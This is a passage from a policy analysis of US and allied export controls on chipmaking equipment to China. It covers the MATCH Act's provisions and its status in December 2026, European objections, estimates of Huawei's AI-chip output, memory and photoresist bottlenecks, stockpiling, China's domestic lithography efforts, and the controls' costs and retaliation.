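1. Within 60 days of enactment, officials list the equipment and the fabs that the act covers. Talks with allied governments start at once.
2. By day 150, officials either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has matching controls or name the countries that don't.
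3. For the countries they name, officials must extend American controls to the equipment. They can claim jurisdiction over whole machines, restrict the American components inside them, or do both.
4. They can postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to comply.
5. If an ally later adopts the controls, officials may lift the American ones. If it then weakens them, officials have 60 days to put them back.

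The whole act would expire after five years.

The draft's definition of covered equipment is close to Khan's idea of a chokepoint. It covers machines that no "country of concern", chiefly China, makes in high volume and to a standard comparable with the market leader's. It includes all immersion machines regardless of their overlay, which would end the argument over 1.5 and 2.4 nm. The draft would bar these machines from all of China except existing fabs that foreign companies own and run. Officials would have to apply a policy of denial, which is stricter than the presumption of denial that Khan wanted.

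The draft's list of covered fabs goes well beyond Khan's proposal. Besides advanced fabs, it includes any site connected with Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong or a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. These sites could buy almost nothing made with American technology. The equipment makers would lose access to the foreign subcomponents that McGuire and Ball worried about. The draft would also stop chipmakers' purchases for old production lines that have no part in AI. Khan objected to controls at 90 nm because they would hand customers to SMEE, and the same objection applies to the draft's restrictions on those lines.

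The draft also requires a licence, under a policy of denial, for any servicing of equipment at a covered fab. Servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates and advice on good maintenance. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that tighter sales rules together with an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. This forecast, like the others about servicing, is untested on immersion machines.

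Baumgartner himself proposed a milder version in June, as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) would give allies 240 days, apply a presumption of denial to exports, and require a licence for servicing without instructing officials to refuse it. Officials would consult allies on which machines to cover, and the amendment names candidates such as optics, lasers and deep-ultraviolet light sources. The light sources give America leverage because ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes them for ASML's machines in San Diego. The amendment would also bar officials from granting allies extra time if doing so would harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors.

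### Agreed or imposed

The sponsors argue that voluntary coordination has been tried for several years and that China has used the gaps. Ricketts argues that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to stop it from building its own chip industry, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. American firms already face the tighter rules, so matching controls would also stop foreign competitors from taking the sales those firms have given up. Supporters can point to the 2023 dispute over ASML's older machines, when the Dutch adopted a control after Washington had imposed it.

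The Dutch government objects mainly to the method. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it" (Xinhua, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers four days later. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in the dispute, but its reports quote public statements and draw partly on Politico.

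Šefčovič also said that European controls work and that there is no leakage. He may well be right if leakage means smuggling or breaches of European rules, but the sponsors' complaint is mainly about sales and servicing that those rules allow.

Dutch members of parliament warned American lawmakers in a letter that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it is trying to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Farrell and Newman's theory suggests one way this could happen. If American parts give Washington a veto over Dutch exports, Dutch companies have a reason to look for parts elsewhere. Replacing ASML's light sources would be slow and expensive, so the danger is probably distant, but it grows each time Washington uses the veto.

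The March draft offers allies nothing comparable to the research funding Khan proposed in 2021. It would only have officials report on possible incentives, while its threat is far more specific.

### Status on 5 December 2026

Congress had not passed the MATCH Act as of 5 December, but the act was closer to becoming law than at any time since its introduction. In July its backers arranged to put it in the Senate version of the National Defense Authorization Act, together with two bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Congress has passed that defence bill every year for more than half a century. The White House opposed all three bills over the summer, Semafor reported. Opinion shifted towards limiting chip exports in November, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman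 whom American authorities suspected of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for such limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve including the three bills in the final package. Faisal, drawing partly on Bloomberg, reported that allies would have 150 days to align their controls. The March draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators had softened this to a requirement for American permission. If officials routinely refuse permission, the effect will be the same as a ban.

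The AI Overwatch Act, one of the accompanying bills, would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. If it and the MATCH Act both became law, they would commit the United States by statute to denying China both the best chips and the machines for making them.

The package still had to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. The defence bill has been unusually contentious. The House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The White House also usually presses for final changes at this late stage (الاقتصادية, 2026, *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*). A senior European official quoted by 葉 said the White House had answered the EU's complaints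 by calling the act an initiative of Congress. The Dutch were by then appealing directly to Congress. Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced the appeal (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*), and his government's priority was to get the act removed from the defence bill.

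## What the controls have achieved and what they have cost

Khan assumed in his forecasts that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would together block sales of certain machines to all Chinese buyers. They have blocked sales of EUV machines, but they left much of the trade in immersion lithography machines open, and Chinese fabs bought many of them. The results so far come from a weaker policy than the one Khan proposed.

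### The chips China makes

SMIC was starting production at 14 nm in 2019, which McGuire counts as two generations behind the leading companies. By July 2022 it had made a 7 nm chip, and in August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor. In December 2025 TechInsights found a chip made with SMIC's next process, N+3, in a newer Huawei phone. The firm judged N+3 to be an extension of 7 nm, much less dense than the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung had run in volume since 2020. SMIC's rivals have advanced faster than it has, and in November 2025 McGuire put the gap at three generations, or five counting only the nodes where China has all the capacity it needs.

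SMIC does not publish its yields. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's AI chips came out working, twice the share of a year earlier.

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei makes vary widely. The House Select Committee on the CCP collected several for 2025, and Huawei's reported target gives an upper figure for 2026. Most of these figures use the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, as the unit.

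| Estimate | Year | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Officials' assessment of production in China, method unpublished |
| Press reports | 2025 | 250,000 | Huawei's whole output, converted to 910Cs |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 800,000 | Includes chips assembled from stockpiled foreign parts |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | About 300,000 | Assumes that the stockpile runs out and memory stays scarce |
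| Huawei's target | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million processors | Company plan, reported by Bloomberg; a 910C contains two processors |

The highest and lowest figures for 2025 partly measure different things. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million processors for Huawei through front companies. Those processors add to what Huawei can ship but are not evidence of what Chinese fabs can make. A high estimate of Huawei's output may therefore reflect poor enforcement of the chip controls more than a failure of the equipment controls.

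The Select Committee expected American companies to produce and deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States alone in 2025. Huawei's output is 1.4 percent of that by the American government's figure and 5.7 percent by SemiAnalysis's. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have two to four times the performance of Huawei's 910C. If the average American chip were three times as powerful as a 910C, the computing power of Huawei's output would be 0.5 to 1.9 percent of the American total, in line with the 1 to 2 percent that IAPS expected for 2026. A factor of three probably overstates the American advantage, since many of the 14 million chips are not Blackwells.

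McGuire expects the difference in quality to grow. He compared the two companies' published roadmaps and found that Huawei's best chip would fall from 20 percent of the processing power of Nvidia's best in 2025 to 4 percent by the end of 2027. Peddie (2026) later reported, in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, that the training version of Huawei's Ascend 960 would arrive three quarters early, and that the company admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The earlier date barely changes McGuire's ratio, because the old roadmap already had the 960 on sale by the end of 2027.

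Khan also wanted China to keep buying foreign AI chips, but it is shifting to domestic ones. In June, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreated. The main causes are American limits on chip sales and Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers. The equipment controls have, if anything, slowed this shift by limiting how many chips those suppliers can deliver.

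### Memory and photoresist

An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so designers surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips wired together vertically. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The US government restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, and Huawei has relied partly on memory it bought before then.

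This is why SemiAnalysis's estimate fell from 800,000 chips to about 300,000. Those 300,000 chips would need 600,000 processors, while the immersion machines that China bought in 2024 could print 15 million a year, even on the most pessimistic assumptions in the earlier capacity calculation. If SemiAnalysis is right, memory supply would limit Huawei's chip output long before lithography does.

The memory shortage is also partly an equipment shortage. To make HBM, a factory has to etch deep holes through each memory chip, fill them with metal and bond the stack together. American and Japanese companies lead in the etching and deposition machines for this work, which Khan identified as secondary chokepoints. China's main hope is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its largest maker of this type of memory. McGuire noted in November 2025 that CXMT, unlike SMIC and Huawei, was still not on the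 American trade blacklist.

Photoresist is another weak point for China. Chinese suppliers hold under 1 percent of the market for the kind that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James 2026). Most of it comes from Japan. Photoresist keeps for only months, so a fab can't stockpile it for long as it can machines. In 2021, Khan proposed controlling it.

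### Buying ahead of the controls

The Select Committee found that Chinese companies spent $38 billion in 2024 with the five largest equipment makers (Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron). That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and made up 39 percent of the five companies' revenue. In Khan's 2019 table, none of the five drew more than 30 percent of its revenue from China, and four drew 18 percent or less. Purchases of immersion machines rose fastest. McGuire estimated that China bought 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022 and 90 in 2024, when it took 70 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold worldwide.

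Some of this was ordinary growth. China is building most of the world's new fabs for older kinds of chip, and McGuire cites a projection that its share of that production will rise from 34 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2027. But much of it looks like stockpiling, because 90 machines would have been four and a half to six years' supply at the earlier rate.

Stockpiling weakens a chokepoint because once a fab has its machines, a sales ban can only limit its expansion. Slow negotiations give buyers more time to stockpile. The allies took almost two years to get from their first understanding to Dutch licences for the older immersion machines, and Chinese buyers could see the restrictions coming. A narrow control that leads buyers to expect a wider one may even increase the target's capacity in the meantime.

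Foreign toolmakers also sold to companies that Washington was trying to restrict. McGuire, drawing on the Select Committee's data, reported that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from buyers that American firms couldn't supply more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by half. The Select Committee concluded that controls on named companies don't work well enough and that the bans should cover all of China. Its figures support the complaint about uneven rules, but they can't show how many of the machines ended up making AI chips.

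### China's own machines

In 2023, Chinese equipment makers had 14 percent of their home market, up from 6 percent in 2020, and 3.2 percent of the world market. The Select Committee found that the gains were mainly outside lithography, as Khan had expected.

By July 2026 China had started producing its own immersion lithography machines, according to a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The manufacturer, Shanghai Aishengna, was a state-owned company founded in 2023 that had absorbed staff from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT among the first customers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five had arrived and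 that fabs were testing them for 28 nm production.

Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that building a handful of machines is different from building ones that hold their accuracy over thousands of wafers. Five machines on trial do not refute the June forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that China would not make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) nevertheless presented the news as an embarrassment for the group.

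However, by the earlier capacity calculation, ten good immersion machines could print all the processors in Huawei's 2026 target, so twenty Chinese ones would matter a great deal if they could align repeated passes accurately enough for 7 nm. Nobody has shown that they can, and James gives 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese machine of that standard.

The machines also depend on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the immersion machine Yuliangsheng co-developed uses projection lenses from Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is right, China has assembled an immersion machine but has not yet replaced the foreign lenses that set its resolution.

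EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The engineers' role supports Khan's view that know-how was the bottleneck, and a ban on selling machines does little to protect that know-how.

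In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source and said that 90 percent of the source's components were made in China. The source produced 15 watts, and the company was three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026) in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more. Because photoresist needs a fixed dose of light, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long as a 250-watt source to expose each wafer, even if the rest of the machine worked equally well.

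A light source is also only one component of an EUV machine. ASML delivered its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, and chipmakers did not start volume production with EUV until 2019. Chinese engineers already know that the design works, so they may need less time. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that China's announcements of EUV progress were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

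Khan predicted in 2019 that China would not have competitive lithography by the end of 2029. With three years left, the forecast looks safe for EUV. It also looks likely to hold for immersion lithography, though by a smaller margin than his brief suggested.

### Have the controls sped China up?

The most common criticism is that the controls push China to build what it would otherwise have bought. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in January 2023 that China would eventually succeed in developing the machines it could not get. William Reinsch and colleagues at CSIS argued in 2024 that Chinese fabs were replacing American equipment with machines from China or other countries. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has added that lost sales leave American companies with less to spend on research, which slows their progress while Chinese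 companies speed up.

The mechanism is plausible, and Khan relied on it when he opposed controls at 90 nm. A new machine improves only when a fab uses it and reports its faults, and before the controls few Chinese fabs had reason to risk their production on one. Huawei now pushes fabs to take that risk. The Financial Times report describes it funding lithography suppliers and getting their machines into fabs, including SMIC's. Huawei's own loss of foreign suppliers is clearly part of the reason.

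Allen replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency came before the controls. The best evidence is a 2015 Chinese government roadmap, which the Select Committee reproduced, that set targets of home-made immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The American action against ZTE alarmed Beijing in 2018, but the roadmap came before that too. The Select Committee also argued that more restrictions would not lead China to spend much more. The state has put an estimated $100 billion into its main chip fund since 2014, and Chinese equipment makers may already have as much money as they can use.

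That answers the critics' point about subsidies but not their point about customers. A government can fund a machine for years without getting a profitable fab to depend on it, but a fab that has lost its foreign supplier has little choice but to use it.

McGuire accepts that China has advanced but blames gaps in the controls, which let the allies keep supplying machines, parts and servicing. This is compatible with the critics' account, because the controls may have given Chinese companies a stronger motive to advance while the gaps left many of the inputs available. If so, the backfire argument is strongest against partial controls.

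Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since ASML wants to keep selling to China and McGuire helped write the controls. ASML's position has also shifted with its audience. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, sees no competitive threat from Chinese lithography makers and called their progress insignificant. His view is consistent with Wennink's warning only if the threat is very distant.

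The available figures don't show whether the controls sped up China's development of its own equipment. Chinese equipment makers more than doubled their share of their home market between 2020 and 2023, but that period begins before the October 2022 rule, and imports were also rising sharply. The roadmap, which set a target of producing immersion machines domestically by 2025, offers a rough check. Yuliangsheng began testing a prototype that year, according to The Straits Times, and Aishengna's first production machines followed in 2026, so there is no sign that the controls put China ahead of its earlier schedule. But government targets are often optimistic, and without the controls the delay might have been longer.

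A better test would compare similar machines at fabs that did and did not lose American suppliers, before and after October 2022. The critics' case would be stronger if the restricted fabs switched to Chinese machines sooner and those machines then improved faster than types that remained freely available. But this test would measure only progress in equipment. Khan's argument depends most on how many AI chips China makes, and the controls could reduce that number for a decade even if they speed up Chinese toolmakers.

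### Revenue, relocation and retaliation

Khan expected equipment makers to lose revenue, at least at first. Through 2024 their revenue rose instead, because the sales that remained legal grew so much. China's share of ASML's revenue then fell from about 40 percent in 2024 to roughly 16 percent in the first half of 2026, close to the 15 percent in Khan's table. Yet the company's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it warned that it couldn't keep up with demand from AI, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales* (2026).

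Wennink had told investors that if China could not expand, companies would build the fabs elsewhere, after perhaps a "temporary hiccup". The AI boom has made that adjustment unusually easy. Some of the fall in China's share also probably reflects the end of stockpiling. A broad ban during a slump would hurt equipment makers much more. It would also put more money at stake than the $9.6 billion a year that Khan calculated in 2021 for the Chinese market affected by his strictest option.

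American suppliers have suffered losses that these totals do not show. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied companies whose Chinese customers became subject to American export controls, in chips and other industries. The suppliers' shares lost a combined $130 billion in value relative to the market, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment declined. Many also dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. The study does not assess whether the controls slowed China enough to justify these losses.

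Khan feared that companies would move production to countries without controls. Crosignani and colleagues found no evidence that suppliers replaced their lost Chinese customers with ones at home or in friendly countries, but that finding does not show whether suppliers moved production. Equipment makers already had subsidiaries abroad, so they did not need to set up new operations there. According to McGuire, American and allied firms used these subsidiaries to sell to blacklisted Chinese fabs that the parent companies could not supply. The US government extended its rules to such sales in December 2024, and American toolmakers' sales to restricted fabs slowed over the next three months.

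Khan named gallium and rare earths as materials China might restrict in retaliation, and China has since restricted both. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its equipment rules, Beijing announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips. In December 2024, it banned their sale to the United States one day after Washington issued a new package of controls. The timing leaves little doubt that these restrictions were linked to chip policy.

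The larger response came in October 2025, when China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It said it would review uses in advanced chips and chipmaking equipment case by case. The requirement resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China's announcement followed a new American rule that automatically extended blacklisting to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one, to stop Chinese buyers from using subsidiaries to avoid controls. On 30 October the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. China had used a chokepoint of its own to make Washington suspend a control, although Khan had thought drastic retaliation unlikely.
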